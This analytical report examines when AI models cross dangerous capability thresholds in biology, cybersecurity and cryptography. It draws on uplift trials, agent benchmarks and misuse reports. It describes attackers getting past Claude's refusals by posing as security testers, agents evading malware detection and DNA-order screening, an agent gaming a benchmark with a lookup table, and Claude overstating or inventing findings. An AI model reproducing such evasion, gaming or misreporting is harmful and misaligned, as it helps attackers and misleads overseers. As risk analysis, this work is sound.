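Anthropic made the first biological declaration on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the predecessor of today's non-novel threshold. On 17 July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice that level of help.

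Cybersecurity followed in February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as High in that field, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The model was GPT-5.3 Codex, which is designed for programming. In March, OpenAI extended the safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). In July, it treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, but found that none reached High in AI self-improvement.

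On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model that became GPT-6 Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met that level, after the model turned unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system into working attacks. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so OpenAI's conclusion depends partly on what counts as hardened.

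OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November. As quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it rates both of that month's models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, but rates only Astra High for AI self-improvement. A week earlier, Anthropic had declared its own AI research threshold met in an amended S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the US public. Anthropic based the decision on the progress it expected, not on what it had observed in current models.

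| Date | Developer and model | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Weapons help for people with basic technical training | Precaution |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3 Codex | High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Tests and expert assessment |
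| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, no single model | AI research threshold | Expected progress |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, High in AI self-improvement | OpenAI's assessment |

In biology, the dates fit the argument about order. OpenAI declared the level for known threats in July 2025, and 16 months later its newest model still had not reached the level for new ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, reports mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in capability (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that the model belongs at Critical in biology but isn't confident.

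In cybersecurity, OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months, before OpenAI had released any model rated High for AI self-improvement. So models became capable of attacks that need something new before they were, by OpenAI's measure, as useful as a good engineering assistant. The two GPT-6.2 models also show that models can be similarly dangerous but differ in usefulness, since they have the same ratings for biology and cybersecurity but different ratings for AI research.

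All of this is weak evidence about the order in which abilities arrive, because the companies choose where to set the thresholds and how much proof they need before declaring that a model has crossed one. The High thresholds for biology and AI self-improvement aren't necessarily equally difficult to reach, and a lower threshold for research would have produced an earlier date. Companies also change their thresholds. Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two in March 2025, replaced the whole policy in February 2026 and revised the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. In the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic was moderately worried about where OpenAI had set its thresholds, especially in cybersecurity. Precaution also makes the gap between two levels look longer than it is if a company declares the lower level as soon as it can't rule it out but waits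 for good evidence before declaring the upper one. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed its AI research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

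## Do models bring novices up to expert practice?

In July 2025, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution. An experiment on how much models help beginners with laboratory work had begun three weeks earlier in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half of the 153 novices in it could use the best AI models available, and the other half had only the internet. None had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques.

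Their results are the most direct test so far of the premise that a model with expert knowledge can give a novice an expert's skill.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the experiment, which the nonprofit Active Site ran for eight weeks. Four in five participants were undergraduates. Half had a background in biological science, about a third in another science or engineering subject, and the rest in the humanities or something else. Random assignment put 77 people in the group with models and 76 in the group without, so any difference between the groups should come from the models or from chance.

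The model group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. All participants took a four-hour course in using such models before they were randomly assigned to groups.

The study had five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Staff told participants only what to achieve. Participants had to work out a method, choose materials from a list that included useless ones, and make sense of equipment that nobody had explained. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could try each task as often as they liked. The judges didn't know which group had made each sample.

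Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three core tasks (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 people with models (5.2%). U, the ratio of the success rate with the model to the success rate without it, was therefore about 0.79. The group with models did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The P-value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would give a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four.

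The models may still have helped, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

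The other results lean towards the models, with the model group doing better on four of the five tasks. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059, just short of the usual 0.05 standard for statistical significance). Among people who came to nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. The model group also mastered this task about six days sooner.

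Hong and colleagues then split four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The model group was ahead on 21. Pooling results from all the tasks, they estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the main one had shown little, so it deserves less weight. Still, the best guess is that these models gave the novices a modest benefit, and a very large one looks unlikely.

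In some ways, the trial was easier for novices than an attack would be. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one working process. In other ways, it was harder. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, points out in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that many people are slow to learn how to use a model well. Other companies may also need months to build tools that get more out of it. An attacker who spent more than the trial's eight weeks might therefore get further.

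### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Forecasters had expected much more from the models, and the obvious explanation for the shortfall was that laboratory work is a craft. Participants' opinions fit this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, people with models came to think less of the models' help, while people without them grew more convinced that models would have helped.

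A lack of hands-on know-how is part of what holds novices back. But in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on this barrier, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis for SecureBio and RAND, suggests that much of the failure happened before participants began the physical lab work. The reanalysis drew on participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, and concentrated on the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right materials and method. That choice requires only information and reasoning, so a model ought to be good at it.

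Sixty people in the model group got as far as requesting materials. By the original count, 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed. Many of the 56 had requested several sets of materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones, so the 44 failures can't all be put down to poor hands-on work. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted, using what each person did in their last attempt.

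| DNA assembly task, group with models | People |
|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

So only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded at the bench. With the original count, the success rate would be 21%.

The 41% is an upper estimate because people who chose a hopeless plan may also have been worse at the practical work, in which case a better plan would have helped only some of them succeed. If all 60 had followed a workable plan and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12.

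The models' limits and elicitation loss both seem to have held people back in the DNA assembly task. The models often recommended the wrong materials, which a trained biologist would have been more likely to notice. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make the mistakes they found and cope much better with badly worded questions.

That removes one obstacle, but only another trial can show how many novices would now reach the end, and such trials are slow and expensive. The first cost $1.9 million, according to Righetti's post for METR, and four people spent more than a year on it. While it was running, AI companies released four new leading models.

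### Novices on a screen

Models help novices much more when the task is done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology difficult problems from eight sets of tests. Some worked with several mid-2025 models and others with only the internet, and they had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

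The 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Accuracy more than tripled, from about 5% to a little over 17%, but novices with models still got most of the answers wrong. The questions were very hard, and experts did badly on them too. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with the internet scored 5.1%, experts 22.2%, and novices with models 27.7%.

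Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Even so, a student of English or philosophy who can outscore virologists at virology is getting much more help than a search engine offers.

One exception was a long virology design problem, on which people without models scored slightly higher than people with them (58.2% against 53.4%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models made no difference because they had given all the participants the key scientific paper. Anyone who already has the instructions gains little from a model that can find and explain them. The result is shaky, since part of the instructions to participants was missing by accident and some models refused to help. But it fits the idea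 that much of the uplift on the other tests came from access to existing knowledge.

#### What gets lost between model and novice

The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49.2%, experts scored 32.5%, and novices with models scored 25.3%. The novices scored lower than the experts despite having access to models that could outscore the experts. Their elicitation loss, the gap between their score and the model's score alone, was about 24 points. The same thing happened on a broader test of laboratory knowledge, where the loss was about 18 points.

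The simple rule that a user reaches whichever is higher, their own skill or the model's, is therefore too generous to novices.

This is partly because people didn't trust the models enough. Over 80% of those with models tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more tended to do better. But in the laboratory trial, novices ran into trouble with bad advice that they couldn't recognise as bad. A novice can't tell which of these situations they are in. Deferring helps when the model is usually right, so the loss will probably shrink as models improve, even if their users learn nothing. Novices with mid-2025 models scored 27.7% on the virology test, while Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the same test by itself in April 2026, according to Anthropic.

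A very hard general exam was an exception here too. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on more open-ended questions. However, a few participants had found the exam's questions online, so the result is hard to interpret.

Safeguards did little to hold the novices back. Nearly 90% of those with models gave no sign of having had trouble getting round them.

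AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a result that falls between on-screen tests and laboratory work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI and the internet than with the internet alone, and AISI tested feasibility in a laboratory. The contrast with the Active Site trial is large. A model can help a novice a great deal with writing a plan and much less with carrying it out, which is the difference between uplift in knowledge and what Romero-Severson and colleagues call real uplift.

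### Do experts gain first?

A common objection to all this work is that it tests the wrong people. Someone who already knows most of what an attack takes needs only a little help, and probably gets more out of a model than a novice does. If that is right, skilled people will become dangerous first, and will have been able to do damage for a while before a trial finds a clear effect among novices. It would then be foolish to take comfort from a trial in which novices gain little.

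OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 gives the objection some support. It included 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With the model, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a more recent trial. Biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete plan for recovering a known virus. Examiners checked the plans for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Twelve of the biologists used Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed, and six had only the internet.

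The people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than those without a model, but their plans still contained 4.3 critical failures on average. The average with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 was 6.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Nobody wrote a complete plan. The best plan written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and all but two people had at least four.

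Anthropic also ran the model five times without a human, and its plans had 4.0 critical failures on average. So the trained biologists did about as well as the model alone, whereas Zhang and colleagues' novices often did much worse. This suggests that experts lose little in using a model, as the objection supposes. It also suggests that they add little, at least to a written plan outside their own speciality, and that in April 2026 the model's knowledge was the main limit. (The groups were small, and the people with Opus 4.5 had an extra day, so small differences between models mean little.)

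Specialists weren't greatly impressed by the model's help either. Anthropic asked more than a dozen of them to try to plan a catastrophe with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant that the model provided specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. Several specialists independently concluded that the model helps most in subjects the user knows little about. One of them cautioned that people may just be worse at spotting the model's errors outside their own subject, a concern that applies to much of the evidence in this field.

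These trials measured what trained people could plan, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of what they can do in the lab. In his post for METR, Righetti accepts that the Active Site trial addresses only one kind of threat and wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. He expects those trials to be substantially harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and it isn't obvious what should count as success when a team is attempting something new.

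The objection that experts gain more is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The objection is also about who gains first, but which group would eventually add most to the danger depends on how many people are in each.

### Repetition in software

Software is a cleaner test of whether a model can repeat known attacks. An AI agent can do the whole job itself, so the result doesn't depend on a user's manual skill or understanding.

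Biology now depends on software too. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that coding agents blur the old division between language models, which help novices, and specialised biological tools, which help experts. An agent, they say, might build or alter a specialised tool for someone who couldn't do so themselves. Some developers withhold all or part of such tools to prevent misuse, but this works only while outsiders can't easily build their own.

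In October 2026, AISI and SecureBio published *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a test of how easy that is. The researchers asked four AI agents to rebuild three published biological tools. Each agent received the training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, a way to measure its own progress, and either the summary or the full text of the tool's paper, but had no internet access. The researchers then compared each copy with the original on one main measure, where 100% means the copy did as well as the original.

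The agents ran on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. Each made three attempts under each condition, which comes to 24 attempts per tool.

| Tool | What it does | How the copies compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| An unnamed tool whose code is secret | Designs small molecules | All 24 between 98.7% and 101.8% |
| ProteinMPNN (2022) | Finds a protein sequence that suits a given shape | Between 52.9% and 112.5%, with 5 of 24 above 100% |
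| RFdiffusion3 (2025) | Designs new protein shapes, among other things | No convincing copy in 24 attempts |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks. It measures the share of designs that are chemically valid molecules, but it is hard to score badly on that measure, and a valid molecule may still be useless.

ProteinMPNN is a better test. Opus 5 averaged 109.5% with the full paper and 101.0% with only the summary. When Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran the original training code for the same 12 hours, it reached 89%. Opus 5 therefore scored higher than the original recipe in the same time, although it was optimizing for this one score and the tool's designers also had other goals.

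Memory probably helped the agents. ProteinMPNN is four years old and widely copied, so they may well have seen its code in training. An automated check found clear or possible signs of recall in 17 of the 24 attempts. This hardly matters for the argument about misuse when the procedure is public, since an agent that remembers a known method can still repeat it. It does matter for a tool that has never been public, because an agent could not recall it.

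No agent succeeded on RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. Kimi K3 scored zero in all six attempts. Opus 5 twice reached about 60%, but almost all the protein shapes it produced lacked a common structural feature found in 98 of 100 shapes from the original tool. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of around 100% looked like success, but it had more or less cheated. It was supposed to train a tool that designs proteins, and it returned a look-up table of known ones instead.

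It is unclear whether this shows a limit of the agents. The original code for RFdiffusion3 also scored zero after 12 hours, so the task may have been impossible in that time. None of the agents was given a week and better hardware.

The attempts were cheap, averaging about $13 for the simplest tool and $31 for the most complex. By comparison, rebuilding AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took dozens of academics. Someone working without AISI's help would also have to gather the training data and find a model that wouldn't refuse the task. Muthupandiyan and colleagues wanted to include Claude Fable 5, but it refused.

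### What uplift would mean for risk

Suppose that a later trial does find a large effect among novices. How much more dangerous would the world be?

Righetti's risk model starts from this sort of result, a trial in which AI models enable another 10% of science graduates to make a dangerous virus. In the risk model, the number of people able to engineer one rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and expected deaths from epidemics caused by lone attackers rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, a little below Righetti's own estimates.

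In Righetti's scenario, most of the added danger would come from novices, though it may begin with experts if AI helps them first. AI doubles the share of laboratory biologists with doctorates who could make a virus, from 20% to 40%, which adds about 30,000 people. It also enables roughly 2 million more science graduates to do so. Righetti assumes that a capable biologist is five times as likely to try as a capable graduate, even after AI makes graduates more willing to try. The graduates would still add about 14 times as many attempts a year as the biologists, before accounting for anyone who is caught.

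In the Active Site trial, the success rate on the core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with models than without them, far from a gain of 10 points. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people how much that should reassure us, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before the forecasters knew the results, their median prediction was 12% success without models and 27% with them. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%.

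The institute also asked the group to estimate the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, the group lowered its median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nearly half of those who answered again didn't change their estimate.

The forecasters then put the chance of an outbreak at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without. By their estimate, a fivefold rise in the success rate would thus roughly double the risk. This is a much weaker link than in Righetti's model, where an elevenfold rise in the number of capable people multiplies the risk by seven. Much of the difference is probably because the forecasters also counted outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents and attacks by states, which depend little on how skilled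 novices are.

The forecasters expected that if the study were actually repeated, the model group's success rate would be only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues found that about half of those who attempted the DNA assembly had followed a plan that couldn't work, largely because of mistakes that newer models don't make. The 7% forecast for 2026 therefore looks too low, but participants would still have to complete all three core tasks, so better advice about one of them would help only to a limited extent.

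Repetition is easy, then, when the work is done on a computer, a score shows progress, and the thing to be repeated isn't too complex. But in laboratory biology, the models of summer 2025 did not bring novices up to expert practice, and no published trial has tested whether the much better models of late 2026 do. If they do, models gained that ability sometime after OpenAI's precautionary declaration of July 2025, and the interval between help with known threats and help with new ones is shorter than it appears from the companies' dates.

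## When do attacks need something new?

An attacker can repeat a known method only while it still works, and defenders spend much of their time trying to stop known methods from working. If they succeeded completely, the skill that a working attack demands (p) would rise above the best that any human expert can do (F), and every attacker would have to do original research. The argument that misuse demands less than research therefore holds only if known attacks still work against some targets.

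### How known attacks wear out

Repairing the flaw that a software attack depends on is the surest way to end the attack. But the repair also reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program. Attackers then rush to use the flaw against everyone who hasn't installed the repair. Opportunistic criminals now use AI to do this, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's account of misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

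Attacks also stop working once security products can recognise them. When defenders find a malicious program, they write a signature describing the features that identify it, and products with that signature then block the program. The attackers have to build a new tool, which used to be slow and expensive.

One group, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, has automated this work. Its AI agents checked whether security products were detecting its tools, and kept rebuilding the tools until they were no longer detected. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could now, at least in theory, change their tools faster than defenders learn to recognise them.

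The rebuilt tools looked new but did the same things as before. A defence that works by recognising known attacks therefore forces attackers to vary their methods but not to invent new ones, and a model can produce variations easily. A repair is a stronger defence because it removes what the attack needs.

In biology, companies that make custom DNA can screen orders to recognize dangerous ones and refuse them. The Frontier Model Forum, through which AI companies work together on safety, counts this screening among the chokepoints that make misuse less likely to succeed. According to its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), upgraded screening tools can catch some dangerous orders disguised with AI, but the tools will have to keep adapting.

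Models are already fairly good at this kind of disguise. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8% on SecureBio's test of whether an agent can get past screening. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 72.8%. All the versions with OpenAI's full safeguards refused the task. Screening also works only if suppliers do it, and in June 2026 an open letter was still calling for laws to make it compulsory.

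### Why old methods keep working

Suppose 10,000 organisations run a program with a known flaw, and every month half of those still exposed install the fix. After ten months, about ten are still exposed (10,000 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 10). A criminal who will rob anyone only has to find one of those ten. But if a spy wants the files of one specific ministry, the chance that it is still exposed is about one in a thousand.

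So p differs from target to target. An attacker who doesn't care about the victim can pick the target with the lowest p, while one with a fixed target has to accept the p its owners have achieved. These figures are invented, and real organisations differ far more in how quickly they repair things, which further helps a criminal who will take any victim.

Some of the weakest targets are also places where an attack would do the most harm. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) mentions hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely victims. The companies argued that AI makes sophisticated attacks cheaper and available to more people, which would be true even if nobody invented a new attack.

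Many break-ins don't need a software flaw. Anthropic investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it. Most of their intrusions began with passwords or access keys they had stolen or found. One suspect downloaded 1.8 million different Android apps and searched them for keys that developers had left inside by mistake. Another break-in went from a single stolen key to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The owner of a lost key has to notice and cancel it, because a software update can't fix the problem.

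AI has also weakened the accidental protection that some organisations got from having obscure systems. An attacker who came across an old, peculiar and badly documented system might once have given up, because learning how it worked would have taken days. A model can work it out quickly, and Anthropic now thinks that obscurity no longer protects anyone. The model saves the attacker time more than it adds skill, since a patient expert could always have worked the system out.

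*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the widest survey of what attackers do with AI. It compares the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over a year with ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. All 13,873 recorded actions fitted a category in the catalogue.

The survey supports only limited conclusions, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts they knew enough about to classify, and the categories are broad. For example, breaking in through a flaw counts as the same technique whether the flaw is ten years old or the attacker found it yesterday. Still, the survey makes it unlikely that most attackers who use AI are doing anything that would puzzle a security expert.

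The attackers also did not need to be especially skilled. Their technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts of Anthropic's risk score. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may account for some of the increase.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented test of the premise is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

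People chose the targets, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did an estimated 80 to 90% of the practical work. It looked for weaknesses, broke in, moved through the victims' networks and sorted the stolen data. The operators got round Claude's refusals by claiming to be security company employees testing defences.

The group relied overwhelmingly on ready-made tools, mostly free programs that security professionals use to test their own systems. The software the operators wrote connected those tools to Claude, and Anthropic describes its purpose as "integration rather than novel capabilities". Claude also found weaknesses in the victims' systems by itself and wrote code to exploit them. The one example Anthropic describes counts as adaptation to new conditions on the scale of novelty, because the weakness was of a familiar type and Claude researched how to exploit it before writing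 any code.

Guru and colleagues later compared this group with the other accounts in their survey. The group used 30 techniques, against a median of 16, but several accounts they rated low-risk used more than 30. The group still received the highest possible risk score because its agent could carry out one step after another and decide for itself what to do next.

A state-sponsored group presumably already had skilled people, so the premise that would-be attackers mainly lack skill doesn't describe it well. Like the laboratory that is short of hours, the group needed time, and using Claude saved it time. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At that rate, one person could in principle supervise two dozen such jobs at once.

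Claude made many mistakes. It overstated what it had found, sometimes made things up, reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to attacks without any human help, since the operators had to check everything. But operators can easily check a password by trying to log in with it, and a spy who wants to get into some of 30 organisations can tolerate many failures.

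All of this comes from Anthropic's account, and Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. If the group also exploited flaws that only it knew about, without Claude's help, Anthropic might never have known.

The campaign was new only in how it was organised. Anthropic believes it was the first documented large attack that ran mostly without people. By September 2026, the company had found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, down to lone individuals, and anyone could download free software that did much of the job. A method that a well-funded group had worked out became a known procedure within about a year. Attackers as a whole need much less novelty than it might seem, because the rest can copy a method once one of them has invented it.

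### Attackers who find new flaws

Some attackers do look for something new. Anthropic investigated a group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, who had AI agents searching for unknown software flaws around the clock. The group found several in a major security product for detecting intruders and confirmed them in its own lab. A parallel search of network equipment found more than a dozen possible flaws in one month.

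These students had some expertise, since they were studying computing and one had been an intern at a security company. They weren't among the world's leading specialists, but in 2026 they evidently didn't need to be to produce new knowledge of a modest and harmful kind. In some cases, the group still broke into organisations by using weak or stolen passwords.

A lone French-speaking activist did something similar on a smaller scale. The activist used Claude to build an attack on a flaw that nobody had documented in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, and broke into at least four sites with it. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how common such discoveries are. They do show that states are no longer the only attackers able to exploit new flaws. Apart from one case of copying a model, which did not involve hacking, none of the misuse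 in Anthropic's account involved its most capable models.

GPT-6 Astra can do this kind of work even against the hardened browser and operating system in the tests that led OpenAI to rate it Critical. In the same testing, Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that those flaws had been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Although this test was also meant to measure the use of known flaws, Astra found and used two others that nobody had reported.

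In software, exploiting a known flaw and finding an unknown one both involve reading code, guessing where it might fail, trying something and seeing what happens. Each attempt gives a result within seconds or minutes, so a model can make many guesses. A model that is very good at exploiting known flaws may therefore need only a little more ability, or a little more time, to find unknown ones. In terms of the four numbers, F − p is small.

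An attacker needs secret flaws mainly against up-to-date, well-run targets, whose owners have already fixed the publicly known ones. Even then, the advantage may not last, because each use of a secret flaw gives defenders a chance to notice it, and defenders can run the same search themselves. OpenAI is reporting the two flaws from its test to the software's maintainers.

### Factoring: an old method made faster

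Cryptography offers the cleanest contrast between repeating and discovering, because within three months of 2026 AI did both.

RSA is a widely used system for encrypting messages and signing documents. Its public key contains a very large number, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds those primes can read the messages and forge the signatures. Multiplying two primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is so slow for large numbers that nobody can do it in practice. Mathematicians test how large the number has to be by competing to factor a public set of challenge numbers.

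The factoring record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu announced that he had factored an 862-bit number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists the two primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

Both records came from AI agents that adapted existing software. In Weis's case, Claude modified a factoring program to run on graphics processors (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). The run took ten days and about 30 years of processor time, or roughly 1,100 processors running together. The underlying method is decades old. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, classes them as "faster engineering, not a math break".

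Many systems use 2,048-bit RSA keys. By the website's estimate, factoring one with this method would be about 35 billion times harder than factoring Weis's number. At the same rate, it would take about a trillion years of processor time. Better engineering is unlikely to close a gap that large.

*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis thinks many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break the 1,024-bit keys that some old systems still use. In November, agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor such keys and to forge signatures made with them. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) adds that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. As with attacks on unrepaired software, these methods work only against the weakest targets.

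### New mathematics

Anthropic had already used a model to find new mathematical attacks in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two that Claude Mythos Preview found.

The first was against HAWK, a method for signing documents that its designers hope will withstand quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST was considering it as a possible standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. Researchers had already proved that finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK would allow a faster attack, and Mythos Preview found one. Finding, building and checking the attack took about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the number of steps needed to recover a key fell from an expected 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions are still impractical to attack.

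The second attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, which scrambles data in ten rounds. Cryptographers often study weakened versions to learn how much security margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview found an attack on a seven-round version that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Nobody could carry it out in practice, because the attacker would need an impossibly large number of encrypted messages.

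Each attack cost about $100,000 in computing, and neither was led by a specialist. The researcher who worked on HAWK knew theoretical computer science but not this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice about managing the project. On AES, Claude at first refused to try, insisting that nobody could improve on the existing attacks on such a well-studied cipher. The researcher on that project told it to look for new ideas, and over the next three days sent three more substantive messages, all encouraging Claude or telling it not to settle for something easier.

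This is hard to fit with the argument about order. The results were new to the world, and the people who got them could not have produced them alone. A user with a low u got a result above F, which was supposed to happen last.

But those users couldn't easily tell whether they had succeeded. Anthropic says that two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result, which the model had produced in a week. The HAWK result was much easier to check, because the attack can be run. The cryptographer Matthew Green makes the same distinction in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). When an attack recovers real keys within hours, its discoverer can send the program to anyone who doubts it. A theoretical speed-up may need a formal proof, and an expert then has to check that it proves the right statement.

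This asymmetry helps attackers because they can usually tell whether an attack works. The results that are hardest to check are mostly ones that nobody could use for harm.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics" and have always existed. Unlike a mistake in one program, which its makers can correct, a weakness in the mathematics affects everyone who uses the method, however carefully they programmed it, and the remedy is to move to a different method.

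Such methods already exist. The companies say that NIST's newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. They see no immediate threat to the public.

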